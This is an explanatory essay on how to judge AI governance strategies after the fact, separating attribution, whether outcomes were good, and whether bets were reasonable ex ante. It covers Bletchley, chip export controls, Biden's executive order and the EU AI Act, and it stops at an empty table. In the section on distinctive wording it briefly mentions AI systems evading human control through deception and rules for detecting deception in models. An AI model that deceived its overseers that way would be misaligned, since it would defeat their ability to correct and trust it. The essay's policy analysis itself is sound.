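# Judging AI governance strategies in hindsight: attribution, counterfactuals and outcome bias

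## Governance bets and the three questions asked of them afterwards

AI governance covers the norms, laws, institutions and processes through which societies steer the development and use of artificial intelligence. *Advanced AI Governance*, a literature review, defines the field as "the study and shaping of local and global governance systems" that affect AI, so the field includes people who try to change policy as well as people who analyse it. Many of them entered the field because they expect far more capable AI systems and fear they could cause extreme harm, including human extinction. Over roughly a decade, they have paid for research, trained staff for government, briefed legislators and advised on international agreements. Meanwhile, governments have held summits, opened AI safety institutes and restricted trade in AI chips. People disagree about how much this work influenced those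 government actions and whether the world is better as a result.

### A theory of impact, link by link

A *theory of impact* is a stated chain of steps by which some work should lead to a better outcome. For a charity that hands out bed nets, the chain is short. People sleep under the nets, so fewer mosquitoes bite them and fewer of them catch malaria. Research on AI policy needs a longer chain. Allan Dafoe, a political scientist who then headed the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research group in Oxford, proposed an early one in *AI Governance* (2020). In his "two stage asset-decision model", research produces assets, and the assets help somebody make an important decision well. The chain below adds the intermediate steps that his examples imply.

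1. Funders pay people to study a problem in AI governance, such as military competition between states or the antitrust rules that apply to AI companies.
2. The study yields assets. Written answers are one kind; others are a shared perception of the risks, competent advisers, and the credibility and connections that those advisers acquire.
3. The people who hold these assets gain the trust of those with power, or take up positions of power themselves.
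4. A decision comes up. The decider may be a head of state, a general, a diplomat or a chief executive, but also an AI researcher or an activist.
5. The decision turns out better than it otherwise would have, and the world runs less risk from advanced AI.

Much of Dafoe's argument concerns what counts as an asset. In what he calls the product model, a funder buys written answers to specific questions, much as a government that funds vaccine research is buying a vaccine. Dafoe thinks this model badly undervalues governance research. He estimates that perhaps 80% of the value lies elsewhere, in the expertise and authority that researchers gain and the junior people they train and place. For technical research on AI safety, he puts more weight on the written product, though still less than half. He calls the alternative the field-building model, but accepts that the best way to build a field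 may still be to aim at good papers. Governments similarly award science grants on the merit of the research while justifying the budget by the trained workforce and spin-off companies.

Dafoe prefers people to papers because he predicts that any blueprint for the international control of AI, drafted many years ahead, is "almost guaranteed to fail". He draws this lesson from nuclear weapons. H.G. Wells imagined atomic bombs in 1913 and so helped the physicist Leo Szilard to foresee the need for global control. Yet when the United States tried to negotiate such control three decades later, in 1945 and 1946, the result depended on espionage, quarrels over Eastern Europe and the temperaments of a few officials. The most serious proposal, the Acheson-Lilienthal Report, needed the technical brilliance of Robert Oppenheimer and Vannevar Bush. General Leslie Groves nearly scuttled it, and Bernard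 Baruch, who had to present it, distorted it and argued for it poorly. Dafoe concludes that a group of experts who could adapt to the details, and whom the officials involved trusted, would have helped.

The expertise needed depends on how one expects AI to develop. If a single superintelligent system will emerge fast from one laboratory, it makes sense to concentrate on the few groups likely to build it. If AI spreads through the economy as electricity did, dangers will arise in many places, from nuclear command systems to labour markets, and so will chances to reduce them. Dafoe gives weight to both scenarios, and to an intermediate one with an ecology of AI systems, so he wants a broad range of expertise.

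Such a theory is hard to check later, partly because most of its supposed value is hard to count. GovAI's *Annual Report 2020* lists two major reports, 15 academic publications, a syllabus and five op-eds or blog posts from a core team of nine researchers, but by Dafoe's own estimate that list captures about a fifth of the work's value. The theory also doesn't target a particular policy. It predicts that well-prepared people will improve decisions whose content nobody can yet specify, so almost any later policy with some connection to a GovAI alumnus could pass for a success.

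A chain this long also breaks easily. If each of the four links between its steps has an 80% chance of holding, independently of the others, the whole chain has about a 41% chance of holding.

### Who places the bets, and why they look back

A *governance bet* is a commitment of money, people or reputation to one theory of how to influence AI policy, made under uncertainty. Most of the bets discussed here come from the *AI safety community*, the loose network of researchers, funders, advocates and officials who work to reduce extreme risks from AI. Many members have ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good. Members often bypass academic journals, and Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* describes a "parallel universe" that they built for their knowledge instead. As a result, much of the argument about past bets takes place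 in forum posts and comments.

The community's main funder is Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. It advises donors, mainly Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz. Coefficient Giving (2025) reports that they have given over $4 billion with its help, mostly to causes other than AI. Luke Muehlhauser, of its AI governance and policy team, wrote in his forum thread *lukeprog's Quick takes* (2024) that most of the AI money had gone to developing talent and producing basic knowledge. This approach is close to Dafoe's field-building model. The staff spent almost no time advocating particular policies, but their grantees did, and sometimes advocated nearly opposite ones. This makes sense as a hedge, but some grantee will probably have argued for whichever policy wins, so having a grantee on the winning side is weak evidence that the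 funder chose well.

Think tanks and advocacy groups make narrower bets, and they disagree about who holds power. ControlAI, a campaign group, has briefed more than 140 British lawmakers, on the theory that enough informed legislators and public pressure will force a government to act. A co-founder of CeSIA, the French Center for AI Safety, argues in *The invisible side of AI governance* (2026) that the same plan would work poorly in France, because a handful of people in the executive decide French AI policy. About 70% of CeSIA's work therefore consists of private memos and letters, each for a single policymaker. Its staff try to help with whatever an official is dealing with that month, and hope the official will call them when a question about serious risks comes up.

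Funders review past governance bets partly to decide what to fund next. Companies that make no profit eventually close, but Coefficient Giving concedes that philanthropy has poor feedback loops and no comparable way of moving money towards what works. When a grant is meant to lower the probability of a catastrophe, its staff find formal cost-effectiveness estimates less informative, and they rely more on intermediate goals and on ranking grants against each other. Judgements about past policy wins therefore have to substitute in part for measurement. The sums involved may soon grow. In *The Flood*, Leicht expects newly rich employees of AI companies to start spending on policy within a year, and warns that they will find few kinds of organisation to fund.

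They also want to learn. In *12 Tentative Ideas for US AI Policy*, Muehlhauser (2023) recalled writing two years earlier that it was hard to know which policy goals would clearly improve the odds of a good outcome. By 2023 he tentatively favoured twelve, but warned that there were many ways they could do more harm than good. Only experience with such policies can reduce that doubt, and private work makes the experience hard to share. A commenter on the CeSIA post, who works in the same French policy circles, objected that invisible work has no correction loop, because nobody criticises it or sees it fail, and nobody's reputation suffers.

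Organizations that make these bets also want credit for the results. Coefficient Giving states that it "jumpstarted the field of AI safety and security" from 2015 on, in a document that also invites new donors. A CeSIA post opened with a long list of policy outcomes that its author attributed to insiders. When a commenter doubted that CeSIA had brought about the wins it partly credited to itself, the author added a note saying that CeSIA had not been in the room for the vast majority of them.

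### Three questions

"Did it work?" is the usual way to ask about a bet, and it runs three questions together.

Whether the work caused the outcome is a question of attribution, meaning how far an outcome is due to a given actor or action. CeSIA's co-founder claims credit for amendments to a questionnaire under the Hiroshima AI Process, a G7 initiative on advanced AI, including a question about whistleblower protection. The OECD oversees the reporting framework, which monitors how AI companies follow a G7 code of conduct, according to Opinio Juris' *The UK's Contribution to Developing the International Governance of AI Safety* (2025). Adding a question to that framework is a much smaller claim than bringing the framework about, and much easier to check.

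The second question is whether the outcome was good. People who agree about where a policy came from can disagree about whether it did good or harm on balance, and one person's view can change over time. In 2022 Muehlhauser weakly favoured American subsidies for chip factories and AI research. A year later he weakly expected them to do net harm, since they would probably bring dangerous systems closer, and he added that more analysis might change his mind again. If one of his grantees had won such a subsidy in the meantime, he would have changed his answer to this question while still agreeing about where the policy came from.

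Was the bet reasonable *ex ante*, given what the people who made it knew or could have known? The answer depends on the odds, stakes and alternatives at the time, not on what happened later. GovAI's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) looks back on a founding premise, that AI would probably transform the world within decades, which was speculative when the most impressive systems played Go and Atari games. The premise now looks right. Whether it justified founding an institute ten years ago depends on the evidence available then, and whether the institute went on to improve any decision is a separate question.

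An exchange from 3 December 2024 shows how easily the three questions get confused. Muehlhauser listed what he saw as the most concrete progress on worst-case AI risks, including the network of AI safety institutes, the draft code of practice for the EU's AI Act and the chip export controls. He credited dozens of people who had worked for years, mostly behind the scenes. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, replied within hours that his best guess, "very much not a confident guess", was that these efforts had done net harm. Muehlhauser was mainly saying who did the work, while Habryka, who did not deny that it had an effect, was judging whether that effect was good or bad. Habryka then added that the backfiring looked worse "ex-post with a more republican administration". Donald Trump had won the presidential election four weeks before. That result bears on whether the policies did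 good, but nobody who placed the bets in 2021 or 2022 could have known it, so a fair judgement of their decision can count only the chance they should have given it.

No answer to one of the questions settles either of the others. The table gives an example for every combination of yes and no.

| Action | Outcome | Did the action cause it? | Was it good? | Was the action reasonable ex ante? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
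| Bangladesh's food safety authority acts against lead in turmeric after a 2019 study | Blood lead levels fall by roughly 30% | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A man spends his rent on lottery tickets | He wins | Yes | Yes | No |
| A doctor gives a standard antibiotic to a patient with no known allergies | The patient has a severe reaction | Yes | No | Yes |
| A driver goes home drunk | She hits a cyclist | Yes | No | No |
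| A family beside a river buys flood barriers | The river stays low and the house stays dry | No | Yes | Yes |
| A patient buys an expensive sham cure for a cold | The cold passes in a week | No | Yes | No |
| American officials draft a plan in 1946 for the international control of atomic weapons | The plan fails and an arms race follows | No | No | Yes |
| Farmers fire cannons at the clouds to prevent hail | Hail ruins the crop | No | No | No |

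The everyday rows are easy to fill in because everyone knows roughly what would have happened otherwise. Colds pass, and low rivers do not flood houses. The policy rows are less certain. The turmeric case comes from Coefficient Giving and relies on a comparison of blood lead before and after enforcement, so other causes could have contributed to the change. The atomic plan is the Acheson-Lilienthal Report, and a critic could argue that its drafters should have foreseen the Soviet refusal. Disputes over AI policy resemble these two rows more than the other six.

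The independence here is logical, not statistical. Over hundreds of similar bets, the sound ones should succeed more often, so one could infer something about judgement from the results. But AI policy has so far involved only a few large bets, all quite different from one another.

### Two episodes and four views

Two episodes come up often in these arguments. In November 2023 the British government hosted the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, where 28 countries and the European Union signed a declaration on the risks of the most capable AI systems. Britain launched its AI Safety Institute at the same time, and a year later the institute counted ten equivalents in an international network.

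The other episode began in October 2022, when the United States restricted exports to China of the most advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them. Muehlhauser saw "both pros and cons" in these controls. One pro he listed was that they help preserve a unified chip supply chain, which governments could later attach AI rules to.

One view, illustrated by Muehlhauser's list of achievements, is that policies like these exist because of years of patient work by the AI safety community. A rival view is that governments would have acted anyway, which is close to what Barnett (2023) argued in *My thoughts on the social response to AI risk* about society's readiness to take the dangers seriously. Habryka and other critics accept that the influence was real but think it did harm. A fourth group would judge the decision by the information available at the time, and regards judging it by its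 result as a mistake, which psychologists call outcome bias.

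## The case that AI safety work made the difference

Muehlhauser compiled his list of achievements during an argument about tactics. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest and most pessimistic writers on AI risk, wanted people to say flatly that superintelligence would kill everyone if anyone built it. Muehlhauser, posting as lukeprog, encouraged those who believed this to argue it loudly, and called the lack of political will the greatest barrier to reducing the risk. But he thought public argument was a small part of the work, and credited most concrete progress to people "toiling away mostly behind-the-scenes". His list, which he introduced with "arguably", also included some technical research and AI companies' responsible scaling policies, which commit them to stronger safeguards as their models become more capable.

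He was comparing quiet work with public campaigning, both of which the AI safety community does, and he assumed that the community had made a difference. People who replied to Barnett's 2023 post had argued for that assumption directly. One objected that the year's policies did not "just happen" but took a huge amount of effort, much of it from the AI safety community, and that the situation would have been very different without that effort. Another thought that most of the wins of the preceding months would not have happened otherwise, and that the community would need more advocates as opponents of regulation stepped up their lobbying.

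*The invisible side of AI governance* (2026) contains a more recent version. In it, CeSIA's co-founder asked who convinced Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, about AI risk, and who negotiated the commitments in Seoul that led most of the leading AI companies to publish safety frameworks. He also asked who made sure that the EU's AI Office drafted its code of practice with civil society, when the original plan was to draft it with industry alone. He did not know the answer to many of these questions, but he was sure that the outcomes came about "by sheer force of will" and not by luck. He was inferring the cause from the kind of outcome, which is reliable only if nothing else produces outcomes of that kind.

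These people need only claim that the laws, summits and institutes would have had different contents without AI safety work, not that governments would have ignored AI. A commenter on the EA Forum, a discussion site for effective altruists, made the point using German energy policy. Germany was going to have some energy policy, and the people who pushed the country to invest in solar research in the early 2000s were responsible, if for anything, for that investment. They did not have to defend its restrictions on nuclear power or explain its energy policy as a whole. The narrower claim about AI is the most defensible version of the view, because evidence that governments wanted to regulate AI anyway does not count against it.

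### Four mechanisms

Holders of this view describe four ways in which the work could have changed what policies contain. Each should leave different traces.

The most direct mechanism is to have trained people already in post. Good Ventures funds the fellows of the Horizon Institute for Public Service, which places people with technical knowledge in American government offices and think tanks. ML4Good, a training programme started by CeSIA's co-founder, has about 400 alumni. He counts about 150 who now work in AI safety, some of them at the EU's AI Office and Britain's AI Security Institute (formerly the AI Safety Institute). If this mechanism matters, an office with such people should behave differently from a similar office without them, and its policy should change after they arrive. The order of events matters because a minister who is already worried about AI may hire a safety researcher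 for that reason, in which case the appointment is a result of the concern. Alumni who joined the AI Office may well have changed how it works, but their presence there cannot explain why the EU created it.

A second mechanism doesn't require anyone inside government. Officials who suddenly have to respond to an event, such as the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, take up whatever proposals are ready. If this happened, the policy should appear soon after the event and match an earlier document in details that an official would be unlikely to come up with alone. Only specific proposals can pass this test. If someone suggests that governments could make owners of AI chips register their location, and a government later does so, the resemblance is weak evidence of influence. The evidence would be strong if the proposal had been for the US Department of Energy to hire three full-time staff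 to collect annual reports on every Nvidia A100 and H100 chip, and the department then hired three people to do that.

Much of the community's early output was vague. Readers of Muehlhauser's twelve ideas pointed out that items such as licensing and information security requirements were far from the text of a bill, and others recalled that governance researchers had few requests for any government until about 2023. The Center for AI Policy, a small advocacy group in Washington, did write a bill. It mainly planned to have the text ready and legislators familiar with it when a crisis came. The group closed after failing to raise enough money, so its version of the mechanism was never tested.

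Public statements are supposed to work by making concern respectable. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning nonprofit, organised an open letter to ask AI companies to pause the training of their most powerful systems for six months. No company did, but one grantmaker thought the letter gave European policymakers context that made their conversations with The Future Society, a quieter think tank, more productive. A commenter familiar with Australian politics wrote that it had been close to hostile to AI safety until a few months before the Bletchley summit. He was certain that the community's work had helped make the subject normal for senior decision-makers, but he called it only a "real possibility" that this affected what Australia did at the summit.

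If this mechanism is real, officials should change their language after a statement and cite it, and the change should be larger in countries where the statement got more coverage. Timing alone is weak evidence, because the letter came out four months after ChatGPT and in the same month as GPT-4, and either product could have changed minds on its own. It is also hard to credit the quiet work in particular. A colleague of CeSIA's co-founder suggested that insiders could push at all only because of outside pressure. The co-founder partly agreed, but answered that someone still had to act on the opportunity. If both the pressure and the quiet work were necessary, neither group can claim the whole result.

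Help with drafting is the easiest of the four to check. UNESCO, the UN's cultural and scientific agency, has a working group on red lines for AI, meaning things that nobody should do with AI or that no AI system should do. *The invisible side of AI governance* reports that the group's draft covered how people use AI but not how AI systems behave, so loss of control was largely missing. CeSIA objected and wrote a section on behaviour, which the working group added. CeSIA also helped add a question to the G7's questionnaire for AI companies about the thresholds at which a model's risks would become unreasonable. Anyone with the successive drafts and CeSIA's memos could check both accounts. If they are true, the wording should change after CeSIA intervened, and the new wording should resemble the memos.

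Gabriel Alfour of ControlAI objects to this kind of evidence. Groups that do such work often measure success by how much of their language official documents adopt. Alfour argues that officials adopt language they already found acceptable, so a group that scores well may have adjusted itself to the officials. CeSIA's co-founder takes the objection seriously, and his description of a typical memo gives it some support. He often tells an official that a phrase is politically safe because another official document already contains it. The objection applies less to the UNESCO section, since the draft had left the subject out, but the report is not binding.

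### Critics who say the same

People who dislike the community's influence often give the same account of it. Brendan Bordelon, who found the first mechanism alarming, described it in Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* (2023). He reported that Open Philanthropy was paying, through Horizon, for fellows who worked on AI in congressional offices and federal agencies.

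In the same month The Citizens, a British campaign group, examined the government's Frontier AI Taskforce, which it described as driving the agenda of the coming summit. It attributed the summit's focus on existential risk, rather than the harms AI was already causing, to the combined influence of large technology companies and effective altruism. It profiled four people. David Krueger, an AI researcher, had received grants worth more than $2.3 million from funders linked to effective altruism. Paul Christiano had run a team at OpenAI and had advised Open Philanthropy when it gave the company $30 million. The Citizens criticized the other two, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the investor Matt Clifford, for their links to Google and other technology companies. It therefore had evidence of two possible influences but no way to tell which one mattered. It also never identified a decision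 that any of the four had changed. Its profiles end with questions about why the government had picked these people, and one possible answer is that Sunak was already interested in extreme risks.

The American right has since taken up the accusation. Scribner (2026), in *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman*, reported that leading voices in the Trump administration attacked effective altruism by name in September 2026. Gold (2026), in *Behind the Trump administration's pro-AI meme campaign*, described an online campaign that cast effective altruists as the enemy. A month later Wang (2026), in *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative*, alleged that effective altruists had used a "sprawling network" of political action committees, funders, research groups and advocates in a premeditated effort to win public support for a government-mandated slowdown.

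The AI safety community's supporters and critics agree on this. Their agreement is good evidence that the community had money and access, because The Citizens and Bordelon looked for names, posts and grants and found them. It is much weaker evidence that the access changed policy, for two reasons.

Supporters and opponents draw on the same sources, so their agreement that the work had influence is not independent evidence. For its claims about Christiano, The Citizens linked to Open Philanthropy's own grant page and to the EA Forum. Funders publish their grants and researchers describe their careers, and both sides infer influence from what they read there.

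The other is that both sides benefit from a large estimate. A funder who shaped national policy can attract donors, and a politician who opposes regulation would rather fight a small, odd-sounding movement than a worried electorate. In September, critics of the administration called the attacks on the movement a distraction from growing public concern about AI, according to *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Forlini, 2026). An opponent with that motive would probably exaggerate the movement's influence whether it was large or small, so the exaggeration is weak evidence of how large it was.

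### The argument from distinctive wording

The best argument that AI safety work made the difference relies on the texts of the policies, which nobody wrote to claim credit. Some of these policies address fears that few people outside the AI safety community had at the time.

President Biden's executive order on AI of October 2023 is the usual example. A year earlier, his White House had published a *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*, which dealt with discrimination by algorithms, privacy, and the right to reach a human being instead of a machine. The executive order covered these subjects too, but it also required companies to report on very large training runs, and it defined a class of dangerous models partly by their potential for "evasion of human control or oversight through means of deception or obfuscation". An official worried about biased hiring software has no reason to write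 that phrase, which is close to the central concern of someone who has spent years on the problem of AI systems that deceive their makers. A commenter on Barnett's post thought that governments had plenty of appetite for AI rules without any talk of extinction, but even he believed that the order would have looked more like the *Blueprint* without people worried about existential risk.

The EU's AI Act changed in a similar direction. The European Commission's proposal of April 2021 sorted AI systems by their use, with strict rules for areas such as hiring and policing. The version negotiators agreed on in December 2023 added duties for general-purpose models that pose "systemic risks", a category presumed to include any model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations. That threshold is consistent with concern about how capable a model is, regardless of its use.

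The argument is stronger the less likely it is that anyone else would have chosen the same words. CeSIA's co-founder counts as a win a G7 declaration that mentions cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, since the previous declaration mentioned no such risks. But defence ministries worry about all of these without prompting, and the declaration left out loss of control, the risk most particular to the AI safety community. The wording that got in could have come from several groups, so the G7 text is much weaker evidence than the phrase about evading human control.

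Even a distinctive phrase is better evidence of which idea reached an official than of who delivered it. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all signed a public statement in May 2023 that compared the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war, and these companies had their own access to ministers. An official could have picked up the idea from them, or from a newspaper. Supporters can answer that the companies got it from the community, and Muehlhauser does note that writings on AI risk had influenced many of the people involved years before. But that answer credits old books and blog posts much more than the particular grants and placements of the 2020s, which funders want to assess.

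### What the lists leave out

Muehlhauser and CeSIA's co-founder listed things that happened but left out comparable efforts that failed. Without those, readers can't tell how much AI safety work contributed.

Suppose that advocates back 50 measures over several years, and that governments would have adopted one in ten of them anyway. About five will become policy even if the advocates have no influence, and for each one somebody will be able to truthfully describe meetings, memos and years of work. If governments would have adopted only one in fifty, five successes would be evidence that the advocates had influence, but the list of successes would look the same. To tell the two cases apart, one needs to know how many measures the advocates backed and how often similar measures pass when nobody backs them.

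Tech Policy Press' *The End of the Beginning for AI Policy* includes California's SB 1047 among the well-known failures. The bill would have put safety duties on the developers of the largest models, but the governor vetoed it in 2024, and the fight energised opposition to AI safety policy. The article also faults safety advocates for failing to protect Biden's executive order from partisan attack. President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office. The article treats Britain as the exception, because a new Labour government mostly kept its predecessor's commitments. Less visible failures are harder to count because few people publish advice that ministers ignored.

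These failures do not refute the view, since work can be necessary for a result without being enough to secure it, but they do count against "sheer force of will". Much the same community, with much the same determination, was at work at the time of both the Bletchley summit of 2023 and the Paris AI Action Summit of early 2025, where the American vice president, JD Vance, announced that he had not come to talk about AI safety. Transformer's *Doing AI safety policy when governments aren't interested* lists several possible reasons for the change, including new governments, other priorities and a stronger sense of competition over AI, all of which are largely outside the community's control. If effort decided the outcome, Paris should have looked more like Bletchley. The contrast fits better with the narrower claim about contents, that prepared people can shape a policy once a government wants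 one but can do little when it does not.

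## The case that the policies would have come anyway

If prepared people can shape a policy only once a government wants one, something else has to explain why several governments wanted one in 2023. Matthew Barnett's explanation was that AI frightens people as it becomes visibly powerful, and that governments then regulate it whether or not a small movement asks them to. He published his post on 1 November 2023, two days after Biden signed the executive order and on the first day of the Bletchley summit.

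Barnett was arguing against what he called the assumption of an inattentive humanity, which he found in many stories about AI catastrophe. In one of them, by Marius Hobbhahn, somebody uses AI to make a virus that kills about a thousand people, and the public forgets it as quickly as it would forget an oil spill. Stefan Schubert had objected that people understand oil spills and don't expect one to lead to more, whereas harm from a new technology that grows more powerful every year would alarm them far more. Barnett thought the events of 2023 had strengthened Schubert's point, since governments were reacting to AI that had so far done little damage.

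Barnett expected the reaction to grow. He argued that people often listen to experts, and that AI would improve over years, giving regulators time to study weaker systems before stronger ones arrived. He put the chance at 60–90% that the United States would adopt rules before 2035 with sensible requirements for detecting deception in the most powerful models. But his forecast assumes that the AI safety community keeps working, so even if it comes true, it won't show whether the rules would have been adopted without that work.

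Barnett's evidence about the cause was timing. The community had been warning about AI for years with little response from governments, and the response came within a year of ChatGPT's release. Steady work cannot by itself explain a sudden change, and language models are the obvious candidate for what does. The earlier work may still have been necessary for governments to respond as they did. Siebe Rozendal made roughly this reply to Barnett. He thought that years of groundwork had made the risk credible, and had made it easy for eminent scientists such as Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton to read the arguments and voice their concern openly.

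Barnett's list of signs that society was waking up also included the open letter calling for a pause and the public statement on extinction. Campaigning groups inside the AI safety community organised both, so neither is evidence of what society would do without that community. The executive order, the summit and the hearings in Congress are better evidence, though the community may have influenced those too.

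### How often policy changes at all

Another reader, Harrison Durland, asked for base rates. He worried that governments would delay or weaken their promises and then move on to the next crisis. The best available figures come from *Lobbying and Policy Change* by Baumgartner, Berry and colleagues (2009). Between 1999 and 2002 they interviewed more than 300 lobbyists and officials in Washington about 98 issues, and they followed each issue for four years. They found the issues by asking lobbyists what they had worked on most recently, so the sample includes obscure disputes that never reached the news.

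After two years, policy had not changed on 68 of the 98 issues. After four years, it had not changed on 58, had changed modestly on 13 and had changed significantly on 27. Money made little difference. The side with more resources won between 45% and 56% of the time, depending on the measure, partly because a well-funded campaign tends to provoke a well-funded opposition. The president mattered much more. Significant change followed within two years on seven of the twelve issues where the administration pushed for change, but on only one of the eighteen where it defended the existing policy.

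These figures support Barnett's argument in one respect. In 2023 the American president and the British prime minister both wanted to act on AI, and a government's own wishes predict change better than the resources of the groups around it. But someone may have persuaded those leaders, so we would still need to know why they wanted to act. We also can't tell from these figures what lobbying achieves, because every issue in the sample had lobbyists, which left no comparison group.

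In another respect, the 98 disputes count against Barnett. He started by assuming that governments regulate frightening new technologies by default, but in most of these disputes nothing happened. He could answer that most of them concerned established programmes with defenders, whereas in 2023 there was little AI policy to defend.

Since then, public concern has not been enough to produce legislation quickly. A Gallup poll of October 2025 found that 80% of Americans wanted rules for AI safety and data security even if the rules slowed development. Yet federal policy had been clearing obstacles for the industry, according to *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, while Britain's AI bill had stalled and the EU had delayed and slimmed down key parts of its AI Act. But Barnett's forecast runs to 2035, and a long stalemate can end abruptly. In the study by Baumgartner and colleagues,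 when policy changed, the change was significant twice as often as it was modest.

### Policy windows

In 1984, the political scientist John Kingdon published the standard account of how such stalemates end. As *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (Signé, 2026) summarises it, three "streams" run through a political system more or less independently: the problems that officials recognise, the solutions that experts work out, and political events such as elections and shifts in public mood. A policy gets onto the agenda when the three meet during a brief *policy window*. A crisis can open a window, and so can *policy entrepreneurs*, people inside or outside government who promote a solution and look for chances to attach it to a problem.

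ChatGPT fits the role of the crisis well. It made AI a recognised problem almost at once, without help from any think tank. Kingdon's account also leaves room for the AI safety community to have influence, because an open window doesn't determine which solution is adopted. Cairney and Zahariadis (2016) point out that many windows close before anyone has used them. Signé cites work by Birkland, who found that a dramatic event doesn't open a window automatically. Much depends on whether organised groups are ready to act on the event.

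Research on AI in particular suggests that general alarm has only a limited effect on policy. A 2024 study by Schiff, described by Signé, compared discussion of AI on social media with the attention that policymakers gave it. Policymakers followed the public when people discussed the economic side of AI, but not when they discussed its ethical implications. Public attention may therefore explain why Congress took up AI, but not why anyone in government worried about models that deceive their makers.

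### China and Europe as a comparison

A commenter on Barnett's post argued that if AI policy depended on people who worry about extinction, places where those people have little influence would have little AI policy. China and the EU both had plenty. The commenter dated China's deepfake rules to January 2022, when the regulator published a draft. The rules took effect a year after that, but the later date does not weaken the argument.

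| Measure | First draft or proposal | Final text | In force |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | April 2021 | June 2024 | August 2024 |
| China: recommendation algorithms | August 2021 | December 2021 | March 2022 |
| China: deepfakes and other synthetic media | January 2022 | November 2022 | January 2023 |
| China: generative AI | April 2023 | July 2023 | August 2023 |

The European Commission made its proposal 19 months before ChatGPT came out, and China's regulator finished the deepfake rules five days before. So governments were willing to regulate AI before language models became famous. This supports Barnett's general assumption about frightening technologies better than it supports his explanation of 2023, in which language models were the trigger. The Chinese rules on generative AI fit that explanation better, since the draft appeared less than five months after ChatGPT.

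The comparison holds the technology roughly constant and varies the influence of people worried about extinction, but much else varies too. The Chinese government has its own reasons to control what algorithms show people, and its rules on generative AI require output to reflect "core socialist values". The EU routinely regulates many kinds of products. Neither case shows what an American or British government would have done without the AI safety community. The closest thing to an American baseline is the *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*, which came out about eight weeks before ChatGPT and had no legal force.

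Concerns about the safety of the most advanced AI also began to surface among China's leading scientists around 2020, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2024). Another commenter cited a 2019 Chinese white paper that mentioned the possibility of algorithmic "self-improvement". Chinese experts may have arrived at these ideas independently, which would support Barnett's argument, or they may have read the same Western authors as people elsewhere.

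The largest gap is in what the rules cover. The commenter thought China's requirement to test models was probably common sense and owed little to the Western researchers who had popularised such tests. But the Chinese testing standard he linked to defines misbehaviour quite differently from how those researchers do, and does not focus on catastrophe. The EU's original proposal had no category for models with systemic risks. The comparison is good evidence that some AI regulation would have come anyway, but not that it would have included these particular policies.

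### Existence, content and date

The same commenter conceded the same about Biden's executive order, and concluded that governments would regulate AI anyway but might do it badly. Barnett replied that he had drawn the same conclusion. He had urged effective altruists to spend less effort on bringing about regulation and more on making it well targeted. He cited the 1998 American copyright law as a warning, since it banned people from bypassing digital locks even when they infringed no copyright and may have discouraged cryptography research.

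Much of the disagreement goes away once one separates three things an actor can cause: a policy's existence, part of its content, and its date. Biden would probably have issued some order on AI anyway, given the *Blueprint* and the public mood after ChatGPT, but that order is unlikely to have included the clause on evading human control. Someone can therefore believe both that the order would have come anyway and that the AI safety community changed it, and several people in the debate did.

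The date gets less attention than the other two, although policies that would have come anyway might have come much later. One reader of Barnett's post observed that tobacco and asbestos companies delayed effective regulation for decades. If AI rules were just as certain to come and just as slow, getting them sooner could be very valuable.

### What 18 months are worth

Suppose that a campaign gets a law on AI testing into force in January 2024, and that without the campaign the same law would have come into force in July 2025. Suppose also that the law does 10 units of good a year. By the end of 2033 it has done 100 units of good, but 85 of those would have come anyway. The campaign's counterfactual impact is the other 15, plus or minus whatever the early start locked in:

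credit = (yearly benefit × years gained) + lasting effects of starting early

The second term can easily be larger than the first. If the early law becomes a model for other countries and so does 2 more units of good a year from July 2025 than the later law would have done, that adds 17 units over the remaining eight and a half years, and the credit comes to 32. But if legislators acted before they understood the technology, and their mistakes are hard to correct, the early law might do 2 units less good a year than the later one. The credit is then 15 minus 17, or −2, which means the campaign did slight harm by winning early.

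The benefit may also vary from year to year. A law meant to prevent disasters from very powerful AI does little good in years when no such AI exists. If the danger begins in 2030, having the law in 2024 rather than 18 months later achieves almost nothing directly. Nearly all the credit must come from lasting effects, such as an agency having more time to hire and train staff.

Nobody knows how long the delay would have been, so an estimate has to average over several possibilities. If we ignore lasting effects and assume a 90% chance that the law would have come 18 months later and a 10% chance that it would not have come by the end of 2033, the expected credit is 0.9 × 15 + 0.1 × 100, or 23.5 units. The 10% chance accounts for more than two-fifths of that credit.

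Evidence on how often a delay becomes permanent is scarce. *The aftermath of ballot box success and failure* compares American municipalities where a referendum on land conservation barely passed with others where one barely failed. The narrow losers later passed about 0.28 more referendums each than the narrow winners, closing a little over a quarter of the initial gap. Some defeats therefore only delayed passage. But the losers made up this ground because somebody went back to the voters, whereas the question about the AI safety community is what would have happened without its efforts.

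Biden's order shows how a delay can become a permanent loss. He signed it on 30 October 2023, so an 18-month delay would have pushed it to the end of April 2025. By then Donald Trump had been president for three months, and he would not have issued the order himself, since he revoked the real one. Anyone who thinks the order would have come anyway therefore has to believe it would have come within about 15 months of when it did.

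## The case that the influence was real and did harm

In December 2024, Oliver Habryka guessed that the policies on Muehlhauser's list had done net harm, and he partly blamed how people had won them. Within the next few months, Ben Landau-Taylor argued that activists had sped up AI, and Anton Leicht argued that they had tied AI safety to one American party. All three arguments are theories of impact that end in harm, so a reader can check each step.

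### Quiet work and its side effects

Habryka and Muehlhauser agreed that the main obstacle was a lack of political will. Muehlhauser, posting as lukeprog, thought public argument would have limited effect while the evidence was unclear, AI had automated little of the economy and AI failures had killed few people. Habryka thought the harm began when people pushed ahead without political will. He argued that officials won't act on an extreme risk they don't believe in, so advocates attach their proposals to short-term issues that are already popular, often without being able to state their real motives. When the other party takes power, it throws out the whole package.

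He applied this to four policies but gave most of them a sentence or less. The table fills in the steps he left out.

| Policy | Chain from the policy to the harm | Link with the least evidence |
|---|---|---|
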